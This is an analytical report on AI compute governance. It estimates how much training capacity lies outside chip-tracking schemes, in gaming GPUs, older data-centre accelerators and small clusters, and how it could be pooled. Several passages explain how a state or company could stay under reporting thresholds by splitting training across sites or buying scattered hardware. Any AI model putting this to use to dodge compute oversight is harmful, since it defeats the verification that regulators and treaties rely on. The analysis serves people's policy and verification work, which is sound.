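# Gaming GPUs, older AI chips and the computing power that chip tracking leaves out

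## What chip tracking counts and what it leaves out

Chip tracking means recording how many specialised AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Most of the people interested in it work on rules for artificial intelligence. A government that wants to know whether a company is training a very powerful AI system needs something physical to check, and so do two governments that have agreed to limit such training. Chips suit this purpose better than most things because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and the largest training runs use many thousands of them at once.

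But such records leave out a good deal of computing power. The graphics card in a gaming PC does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip. Universities and company server rooms still run data-centre chips from before the present boom, and some offices and laboratories that are not on any list of sites have small groups of new chips. The untracked tail is all the hardware that can do AI work but that a given tracking scheme does not count.

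### FLOP, FLOP/s and the need for many chips

Developers train current AI models by adjusting billions of numerical weights in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Each step takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of the hardware. The two are easy to confuse in print. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

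Nobody trains a large model on one chip because it would take too long. The Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a usual number format for training. Real runs never reach the full rating, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, an H100 would do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure used in several laws, would take one H100 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years. With 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation, it would take 29 days.

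The chips also have to work together closely. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and chips that process separate batches of data must normally combine their results before the next step can begin. A training cluster therefore needs fast links as much as fast chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI clusters, reports that clusters of 10,000 chips were rare in 2019 and that the largest has since reached 200,000. Scattered hardware is a serious topic only because of low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips train for many steps before exchanging updates, so that slow links are enough.

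Since chips differ in speed, analysts express a mixed stock as a number of H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, calculates this number in its public database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. For the first quarter of 2022, it converts an estimated 147,645 units of the older Nvidia A100 into 46,554 H100e, about 0.32 each.

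The number format usually makes little difference to these ratios, but it can for hardware outside the mainstream. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese firm Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e based on its 8-bit speed. The 16-bit speed given in some reports would put it at about 0.35. The V100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2017, has dedicated matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers but not for 8-bit ones, so an 8-bit comparison understates what it could add to a training run. Any H100e figure for untracked hardware therefore needs to include the number format used.

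### Counting chips and finding buildings

There are two broad ways to monitor AI computing power. Chip accounting tracks chips through records of production, sale and ownership. Facility detection looks for the sites that house them, by their buildings, power supply, cooling or heat.

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers without access to any company's order book. For Nvidia, it starts with the revenue from AI computing products that the company reports each quarter, divides it among chip models according to what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Those estimates are off by up to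 15% for the best-documented maker in the industry, and most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A group of chips that made up only a few percent of the total would be smaller than this uncertainty.

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the computing power at that date, according to Epoch AI. Customs records summarised on its *AI chips* page suggest that 72% of what makers have sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Sales records do not show what a chip is used for or whether it is in operation. One Epoch AI estimate, which assumes that installation takes a quarter of a year, is that only 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025.

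A treaty would need stricter tracking than estimates from revenue. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors might track chips directly. Inspectors would first record the location of every AI chip at some starting date, through declarations and visits or by registering chips as they leave the factory. They would then make sure that none moved unnoticed, using cameras in data centres or circuits on the chip that report its location. The plan is conceivable because the supply chain is so narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips.

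Facility detection can work without the owner's cooperation, but computing sites resemble one another. Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI. They also note that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, while about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. They conclude that an agreement should rely mainly on chip tracking, with facility detection as a supplement. This seems right for H100s, but for hardware that never entered the chip records, an agreement would have to rely more on facility detection, possibly at the scale where Scher and Thiergart consider it weakest.

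A list of sites is much less complete than a tally of sales, even when no one is trying to hide anything. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that its list of known clusters covered only 10–20% of the capacity implied by chip sales. Most of the missing capacity probably belongs to companies that never published the details.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have used two kinds of threshold to decide how much computing power deserves attention. Some are based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, and others on the number a cluster can perform per second (FLOP/s).

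Article 51(2) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties such as evaluations and incident reports. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on the most powerful models. Congress has passed nothing comparable. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's sponsors were rewriting it so that stronger state laws would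 remain in force. In early December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

The best-known cluster threshold no longer has legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make owners report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an implementing rule that kept the 10^20 figure but raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.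 His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of new models and does not itself define which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The revoked order shows what a cluster threshold can miss. It set the threshold at 10^20 FLOP/s but did not state a number format, as DatacenterDynamics pointed out at the time. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 in 8-bit. If the order meant 16-bit, the threshold was very high, since no site in Epoch AI's record of the largest sites reached 100,000 H100e until September 2024, about ten months after the order.

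A cluster of 5,000 H100s, a twentieth of that size, performs 2 × 10^18 operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days and California's 10^26 in about 19 months. So a cluster well below the American reporting threshold could have produced a model well within the scope of European law. Twenty such clusters in different cities, 100,000 H100s in total, would each have stayed below the threshold too, because the order counted only machines in a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart use this example and expect that a state determined to break an agreement would willingly accept a 30% penalty for splitting up the work.

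Training-run thresholds do not have this gap. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP on gaming cards meets the definition just as one trained on H100s does. But the developer calculates and declares the total, so an outsider who doubts it has to check it against the hardware.

The smallest amount of hardware worth watching also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A pool of leftover hardware that is too small to matter one year may therefore matter a few years later, at least for anyone content with a model that was at the frontier a few years earlier.

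### Four parts of the untracked tail

*Gaming and workstation cards* are the omission people usually have in mind. Epoch AI leaves them out, along with Nvidia's chips for cars, because it sets out to count flagship AI chips and because Nvidia reports gaming revenue separately from data-centre revenue. It considers the omission minor because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centres, and the other products suit large AI work less well. The revenue argument is weakened by the fact that a gaming card costs much less per rated FLOP/s than an H100, so a tenth of the revenue can represent more than a tenth of the computing power. One borderline case is the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia card for data centres. Epoch AI rounds its sales down to zero for lack of information, although one analyst forecast sales of $2–3 billion for 2023 alone.

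*Older accelerators* are left out if they were sold before the records begin. Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for most other makers. That excludes nearly all V100s and the first year and a half of A100 shipments, which began in June 2020. Epoch AI argues that growth makes old chips unimportant, and a simple calculation supports this for their share of the total. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate had always held, the last two years of sales would make up 1 − (1/2.5)^2, or 84%, of all the computing power ever sold. But a small share of such a large total is still a lot of computing power. One percent of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100e, as much as the world's largest AI data centre contained in February 2025. Epoch AI also overcounts, because it does not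 subtract chips that their owners have retired.

*Small clusters of current chips* are a different case, because the sales totals include their chips but nobody reports the clusters. They are too small for the lists of supercomputers, and from outside they look like any other server room. How much hardware falls into this group depends on the threshold a rule sets. The American order set it at 10^20 operations per second, while one proposed agreement would require registration from 16 H100s upwards. The five largest owners hold 71% of the computing power, but much of the remaining 29% is in big clusters too.

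*Other consumer devices*, such as consoles, laptops and phones, can run small AI models, but Epoch AI judges that even together they provide little computing power for AI. It notes that Nvidia's data-centre sales alone were about $200 billion in 2025, against about $800 billion for all semiconductors, and that ordinary processors are far worse at the parallel arithmetic AI needs. The sales figures again compare revenue, but the hardware's poor fit for AI makes the conclusion easier to accept.

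These devices are untracked by some measures but not others. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, came under US export rules for China in 2023, but no registry shows who owns one after a US shop sells it, and Epoch AI's totals do not include it. Those totals also leave out A100s from 2021, although an A100 in a big enough cluster would have counted towards the 10^20 threshold in the American order. Epoch AI also omits the AI chips of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it believes make up less than 10% of the world's stock. That could still mean a million H100e or more, but these chips are in known buildings, and registering chips at the factory would capture them all.

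Gaming cards are difficult for almost every chip-tracking scheme to handle. Scher and Thiergart define an AI chip using the criteria in the US export controls, which are total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. They warn that if people could pool gaming cards for a large training run, it would cause major problems for verification, and also for privacy, because inspectors would have to take an interest in household equipment. They add that whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably expose such large-scale pooling. That may well be true, but they do not argue for it in any detail. It depends on how much computing power the untracked chips hold, how much of it anyone could join together well enough to train a large model, and whether an outside observer could notice the buildings, power draw or heat.

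## Sales records: how much computing power sits in gaming cards and older AI chips

Nobody publishes a count of the gaming cards in use or a figure for their total computing power. Estimating that total means multiplying the number of cards by the average card's rated speed, and both are uncertain. Older AI chips are easier in one respect, because Epoch AI has estimated their computing power from Nvidia's revenue. All of these figures are based on rated speeds and don't account for computing power lost when the hardware is connected together.

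### How many gaming cards are in use

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counts shipments of add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that plug into a desktop PC. It reports that makers shipped 11.8 million boards in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, 2026) and 12.5 million in the second (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 2026), a rate of about 49 million a year. The firm sells the full reports, and its free summaries contain errors. The first-quarter summary gives year-over-year growth as 28.3% in one place and 8.3% in another.

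The later summary also forecasts an installed base of 193 million boards in 2030, and the earlier one forecasts 183 million in 2029. Peddie expects a decline of 2.5% a year in the later forecast and 3.3% a year in the earlier one. If those rates describe the installed base, working backwards over the five years of each forecast gives 219 million boards in 2025 and 216 million in 2024. The rates could instead describe yearly shipments, in which case the calculation fails. Still, the two results agree well, and a stock of 217 million is about four and a half years of shipments at 49 million a year, which is a believable life for a graphics card.

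There is little hard evidence on how long the cards last. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) assumes an average of six years, based on anecdotal claims of five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. Its pessimistic case is three years, taken from a study of data-centre chips. At the current rate of shipments, a three-year life would mean about 145 million cards in use, and a six-year life about 290 million. The estimates below use these as the low and high values, with 217 million as the middle value.

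Peddie's count leaves out laptops and consoles. Laptop chips must be numerous. In the July 2026 hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, the laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 4060 was the second most common graphics chip, at 3.64% of systems according to HotHardware. The desktop version was at 3.63%, according to TweakTown (2026). If every desktop card had an equally common laptop version, including laptops would double the number of chips but add less computing power, because laptop versions run slower. Manufacturers solder these chips in place, so collecting them would mean collecting whole laptops. Console hardware is even harder to use because console makers restrict what software it can run. The estimate that follows covers only desktop cards, so it understates what exists.

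Shipment figures also don't show how buyers use the cards. In the second quarter of 2026, sales of desktop processors were 33% lower than a year earlier while sales of graphics boards were 6.6% higher, so many boards probably went into something other than a new PC. Peddie notes that high-end cards sold especially well and suspects that consumers rushed to buy before prices rose further. This is the most likely explanation, but a company buying high-end cards in bulk for AI work would affect the totals in the same way.

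### What one card is worth

The GeForce RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card from late 2022 until early 2025. Nvidia's specifications support rating the card's computing power at either a third or a sixth of an H100's.

The difference comes from the precision the card uses when adding numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry of the result is a sum of thousands of small products. The products can be 16-bit numbers whether the running total has 16 bits or 32. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. A 16-bit total therefore loses small contributions once it has grown large. Training depends on those contributions, so developers normally keep the total in 32 bits. An H100 runs at full speed with either size of total, but Nvidia's gaming cards drop to half speed with 32-bit totals.

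The ratings below, in units of 10^12 FLOP/s, come from Nvidia's published specifications. Ratings for the smaller cards are calculated from their published 32-bit speeds, since the ratio between the two is the same across these generations. The last column gives each card's share of systems in the Steam survey. Most shares are for April 2026, from The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Those for the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 are the July figures from HotHardware and TweakTown.

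| Chip | Memory | 16-bit, 16-bit totals | 16-bit, 32-bit totals | H100e (32-bit totals) | Steam share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 989 | 989 | 1.00 | – |
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | 312 | 312 | 0.32 | – |
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | 125 | 125 | 0.13 | – |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 419 | 210 | 0.21 | 0.41% |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 330 | 165 | 0.17 | – |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 225 | 113 | 0.11 | 1.37% |
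| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 176 | 88 | 0.089 | 1.62% |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 123 | 62 | 0.062 | 2.86% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 or 16 GB | 95 | 47 | 0.048 | 1.81% |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 8 or 16 GB | 88 | 44 | 0.045 | 2.45% |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 77 | 38 | 0.039 | 2.57% |
| RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 60 | 30 | 0.031 | 3.63% |
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 51 | 25 | 0.026 | 3.88% |
| RTX 3050 | 8 GB | 36 | 18 | 0.018 | 3.04% |

Counting three RTX 4090s as equal to one H100 therefore assumes 16-bit totals. That may be fair for running a finished model, which tolerates more rounding than training does. For training, it is safer to count six RTX 4090s per H100. Using three would overestimate the gaming cards' computing power for training by a factor of two.

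Other figures in the specifications are even more misleading. Nvidia often advertises speeds that apply only when half the numbers in a table are zero, which doubles the rating again. In plain 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the chip's matrix circuits, the RTX 4090 is rated faster than the H100, at about 83 × 10^12 FLOP/s compared with 67 × 10^12. This comparison is useless for AI training, which runs almost entirely on the matrix circuits, but it matters for reading older estimates of the world's computing power, because some of them use 32-bit figures.

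### The gaming stock as a whole

The typical card is much weaker than an RTX 4090. The ten gaming cards with a Steam share in the table average 0.048 H100e each with 32-bit totals, weighted by that share, so about 21 of them match one H100 on paper. Those ten make up less than a quarter of the systems in the survey. The rest include strong cards such as the RTX 4090 and 3080, but also laptops, graphics built into processors and many old cards without matrix circuits. Peddie's count presumably also includes cheap boards in office machines that never run Steam. An average of 0.04 H100e per board seems a reasonable central guess, with a low value of 0.025 (a little below an RTX 3060) and a high value of 0.048.

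The survey gives only a rough estimate of ownership because Valve, the company behind Steam, surveys a sample of systems, and that sample changes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5060 Saw The Biggest Jump In Share* reports that the RTX 5090 was in 0.60% of surveyed systems in December 2025. The following April, its share was 0.41%. This drop of about a third reflects the changing sample, since owners are unlikely to have discarded that many of the most expensive gaming cards on the market in four months.

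Multiplying the central values, 217 million and 0.04, gives 8.7 million H100e. The low values give 3.6 million and the high values give 14 million. Using 16-bit totals doubles each of these results.

AI Impacts used a quite different method, so its estimate is a useful check. It took consulting firms' estimates of yearly spending on graphics chips, multiplied them by the computing power a dollar bought in each year, and subtracted the chips that had probably failed. It estimated that all the world's graphics processors could perform 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic in the first quarter of 2023. The low estimate of 1.40 × 10^21 assumes a three-year life and the prices of machine-learning chips. The high estimate of 7.71 × 10^21 assumes that every chip sold since 2010 still exists and that buyers got the best price-performance on the market. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, added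 less than 1% to the central estimate.

Converted the same way, the 8.7 million H100e of gaming cards come to 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s in plain 32-bit arithmetic, because gaming cards do half as much in that mode as in 16-bit with 32-bit totals. The two methods therefore agree to within 10%, which is closer than their accuracy justifies. The AI Impacts figure is more than three years older but covers more hardware, including data-centre chips and probably the graphics built into Apple's devices, and these differences happen to cancel. The firms' reports are also behind paywalls, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they include, and AI Impacts itself calls the calculation rough. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the gaming stock is ten times larger or smaller than 8.7 million H100e.

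### Older accelerators

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power each generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided through the end of 2024. It starts from a list of known AI clusters and their chips, and compares the chips' total price with Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the same quarter. The listed chips account for only about a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch AI scales the list up, assuming that the missing clusters contain the same mix of chips. It then subtracts the chips that have probably failed.

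At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, 77% of it from the H100's own generation. The A100's generation, Ampere, had 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 830,000 H100e. The V100's generation, Volta, had 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s (about 82,000 H100e). Pascal, the generation before Volta, had only 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (about 2,000 H100e), so chips older than the V100 are a negligible part of the total.

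The assumption about the mix of chips is somewhat questionable, because the list concentrates on clusters of at least 1,500 H100e, and large sites buy the newest flagship chips. A university with two racks of V100s is unlikely to appear. The method can be far off for such hardware, as the L40 shows. In Epoch AI's series, L40s total 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 2,400 cards. The forecast of $2–3 billion in L40 sales for 2023 would then imply a price of over $800,000 per card. Even at the price of an H100, about $25,000, $2 billion would have bought 80,000 L40s, equivalent to some 15,000 H100e, and the real price was lower. That is still small compared with the A100s, but it suggests that the series undercounts chips used mainly in small installations.

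The number of older chips that still work is also uncertain. Epoch AI draws on two records with failure rates that differ by a factor of three. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each chip. Meta's engineers logged 268 chip-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about nine years between failures for each chip. Not every failure destroyed the chip, so actual lifetimes are probably longer. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

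Under that assumption, about 30% of the Ampere chips and most of the Volta ones will have failed by the end of 2026, leaving roughly 600,000 H100e. An average life of three years would leave about 200,000, and nine years about a million. These projections are approximate, partly because Epoch AI's own series oddly holds Volta constant from the third quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024, even though its model assumes that chips keep failing. Only about 100,000 of the central 600,000 H100e comes from chips sold before 2022, which Epoch AI's sales database omits, and the sales totals already include the rest.

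A chip can be counted in sales totals without anyone knowing where it is. If A100s supplied all of Ampere's computing power at the end of 2024, there were about 2.6 million of them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally of known clusters, lists 41,208 A100s, or less than 2%. It also lists 460,904 H100s and close relatives, about 11% of the more than 4 million that Nvidia has sold. The tally covers a smaller share of the older generation, whose chips are also more likely to have changed owners.

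Owners usually retire a data-centre chip because a newer one does more work in the same space with the same electricity. The old chip often still works and can be resold. A100s and H100s seem to have sold for about half their original price two years after release, and Epoch AI assumes that prices fall 30% a year. At that rate, an A100 that cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 would now be worth around $2,400 to $3,600. Current prices may well be higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which gives owners a reason to keep old hardware running.

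Epoch AI gives only an upper limit on the size of the second-hand market. If owners keep chips for three years before selling them and total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, resold chips can make up at most 1/2.3^3, or about one twelfth, of the total. Epoch AI's data series supports this, as chips installed by the end of 2021 held about 8.5% of the total at the end of 2024.

The same rule implies that this part of the tail is about to grow. The H100s and related chips in operation amounted to about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 3 million a year later. If their owners also sold after three years, chips equivalent to about 2.6 million H100e would come up for sale during 2027, more than four times the computing power of all the older generations today. A shortage could delay this by a year or two. But an estimate of the tail that counts only A100s and V100s as "older accelerators"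 will soon be out of date, and people have trained frontier models on the chips it would leave out.

### The tail beside the tracked chips

When Epoch AI opened its sales database in January 2026, it estimated that the chips it tracks totaled more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only about 12 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that date.

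Estimates of the growth rate have come down. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. That average included 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold; since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suspects they reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

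These rates describe the computing power sold each quarter, so the present total has to be calculated from them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the market, which implies that all makers together sold about 4.5 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would add about 22 million by the end of September 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. The figures for Google's chips are one piece of evidence for this extrapolation. Voronoi gives them 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, which matches growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

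The gaming stock of 8.7 million H100e would then be about a fifth of the tracked total, and the older accelerators would be between 1% and 2%. Epoch AI's total uses 8-bit ratings while the card table uses 16-bit ratings, but this makes little difference here.

The proportions were reversed in early 2023, when Nvidia's data-centre chips totalled about 1 million H100e in Epoch AI's series. AI Impacts' figure for all graphics processors at that time comes to about 4 million H100e when divided by the H100's 16-bit rating, and to more if the matrix circuits in newer gaming cards are counted. So most of the world's capacity for this kind of arithmetic was in private homes a few months after ChatGPT's release. The gaming stock has grown slowly since then. A year's shipments of 49 million boards add about 3.4 million H100e if the average new card matches the current RTX 50 series in the Steam survey,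 at 0.07 H100e each. AI chip makers sold more than that in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

This trend is reassuring for a rule that limits the largest training runs, because the total computing power of gaming cards and older AI chips falls further behind that of frontier clusters every year. It is less reassuring for a rule with a fixed threshold, because that total is still growing, though slowly.

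### How much of it one project could use

Most of the 8.7 million H100e is in cards that no single project could use or obtain. Filtering the cards by memory, working condition and availability reduces the total.

A card needs enough memory to hold its share of a model. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes for each weight, so an 8 GB card would fit at most half a billion weights, leaving no room for data. If a useful card needs at least 16 GB, then 36% of Steam's users had one in July 2026, while 47% had 8 GB or less, according to TechRadar (2026). Both numbers are doubtful. The share with exactly 16 GB had nearly quadrupled from 6.8% in under a year, and HotHardware suspects a quirk in how Steam reads hardware, since the most common cards have less than 16 GB. Tom's Hardware reported that Valve admitted earlier in the year to misreporting memory sizes and changed its method.

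The mix of models is a better guide, and it shows that the filter removes a much larger share of the cards than of the computing power. Among the ten gaming cards with a Steam share, the RTX 5070 Ti, 5080 and 5090, which all have at least 16 GB, make up 14% of the cards but provide 34% of the computing power. Counting every RTX 4060 Ti and 5060 Ti as a 16 GB card would raise that 34% to 52%, but some of them have less memory. A central value of 40% seems fair. Only the RTX 5090 would meet a 24 GB requirement, and it provides 8% of the ten cards' computing power. If its share of Peddie's boards is similar to its share on Steam, there are roughly a million RTX 5090s, with the computing power of about 200,000 H100e.

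The condition of the cards matters less, because the estimates of the stock already leave out retired cards, and a card in a PC that someone plays games on presumably works. Some would still fail under constant load or arrive with worn fans. A plausible guess is that 10% would be lost, or 20% on a pessimistic view.

The estimate is less certain about how many of these cards a project could obtain. They belong to many millions of people who bought them to play games. A project could buy new cards, buy used ones or pay owners for the use of theirs, but sales records don't show how many it could get in any of these ways. The values below are assumptions. A well-funded company might buy about one card in a thousand without much trouble. Getting one in a hundred would take a very large purchasing effort. Only a state that can direct its own importers and retailers, or a payment scheme that millions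 of owners join, could conceivably get one in ten.

Older accelerators pass the memory filter, since V100s have at least 16 GB and A100s at least 40 GB, and the failure model has already removed the broken ones. They are also much easier to get in quantity, because the companies and universities that own them hold hundreds or thousands at a time, in servers of up to eight or sixteen chips, and sell them in batches when they upgrade. It seems reasonable to assume a buyer could obtain a tenth of them, though this too is a guess.

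| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards in use | 145 million | 217 million | 290 million |
| H100e per card, 32-bit totals | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Gaming stock, H100e | 3.6 million | 8.7 million | 14 million |
| Share of that power in cards with 16 GB or more | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| In working condition | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Available to one project | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Gaming cards after filters, H100e | 1,000 | 31,000 | 660,000 |
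| Older accelerators still working, H100e | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1 million |
| Available to one project | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Older accelerators after filters, H100e | 4,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Both together, H100e | 5,000 | 91,000 | 960,000 |

The low column combines all the pessimistic values and the high column all the optimistic ones, so the true figure should lie well between them. The range is still wide, almost entirely because of availability. For gaming cards, availability changes the result by a factor of 100 between low and high. The size of the stock changes it by a factor of four, memory by less than one and a half, and working condition by even less. Better sales data would therefore hardly narrow the range. Evidence about past attempts to collect such hardware would help more, as would evidence about buyers, for instance in China, who have put gaming cards into data centres.

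Under the central assumptions, older accelerators contribute about twice as much computing power as gaming cards, although the gaming stock is more than fourteen times as large before adjusting for availability. The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on two guesses about availability, but the older accelerators probably do contribute more. A thousand A100s from one seller provide as much computing power as about 3,500 gaming cards of the 16 GB class, and the buyer has to deal with only one owner.

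In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say they think verification should apply at the scale of thousands of AI chips running for several months. They include "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among what inspectors would have to rule out. The low estimate of 5,000 H100e already reaches that scale. The central estimate of about 90,000 H100e is close to the 100,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, although scattered and outdated hardware does not work as well as a modern cluster.

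The purchases would be hard to spot in sales figures. The 31,000 H100e of gaming cards in the central estimate equal about 350,000 cards with 16 GB or more, or 3% of the boards that makers shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Shipments rose by twice that many cards from the first quarter to the second, and Peddie attributed the second quarter's strong high-end sales to nervous consumers.

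## Engineering calculations: what a pooled card contributes to training

An RTX 4090 is rated at 165 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations a second), but it averages less than that in a training run because it loses time fetching weights from memory, exchanging results with other cards, and waiting for cards that are slow or have failed. These losses are modest in benchmarks with a few dozen gaming cards in one place, but they grow with the size of the pool.

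### Memory per card

A model takes up much more memory during training than afterwards. In the usual setup, each weight needs a 16-bit working copy (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), which is the correction calculated for that weight, and a 32-bit master copy (4 bytes). Adam, the standard method for updating weights, adds two 32-bit running averages (8 bytes), bringing the total to 16 bytes per weight. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure, which gives 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights and 512 GB for one with 32 billion. A model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so 47 cards can hold such a model with only 8 GB to spare between them.

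Training needs spare memory for activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces and the gradient calculation uses later. Activations grow with the length of the text. For an 8-billion-weight model, a single text of 16,000 tokens (word fragments) produces 68 GB of them, according to Luo and colleagues. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) estimates that training Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 8,192 tokens takes 46 GB per chip on 64 A100s, or 2.9 terabytes in all, 2.6 times the bare figure. A finer split needs 26 GB per chip on 128 A100s and 23 GB on 256, so even 256 RTX 4090s would barely have room. These splits also depend on the A100's fast links.

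Engineers can reduce the memory needed in several ways, each with a drawback. They can discard most activations and recalculate them when needed. According to *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system for training on RTX 4090s, this frees 90% of the activation memory but increases computation by 33%. When many copies of a model train side by side, they can also split the master weights and running averages between them, so each card stores only a small part. That leaves 4 bytes per weight for each copy, or 280 GB for the 70-billion-weight model, which fits on 12 cards before activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-weight model on 64 RTX 4090s this way and had about 5 GB per card left for activations.

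A third method keeps most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and sends each layer to the card when it is needed. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, trained a 7-billion-weight model this way on a single 16 GB gaming card, using 54 GB of ordinary memory, which they describe as the limit for a high-end gaming PC. Luo and colleagues' RoundPipe software needs about 20 bytes of ordinary memory per weight, so a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.4 terabytes in every server. An operator can build servers with that much memory, but unmodified gaming PCs in a pool would not have it.

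Small memory therefore seldom rules out training. It makes the operator spread a model over more cards or do extra calculation.

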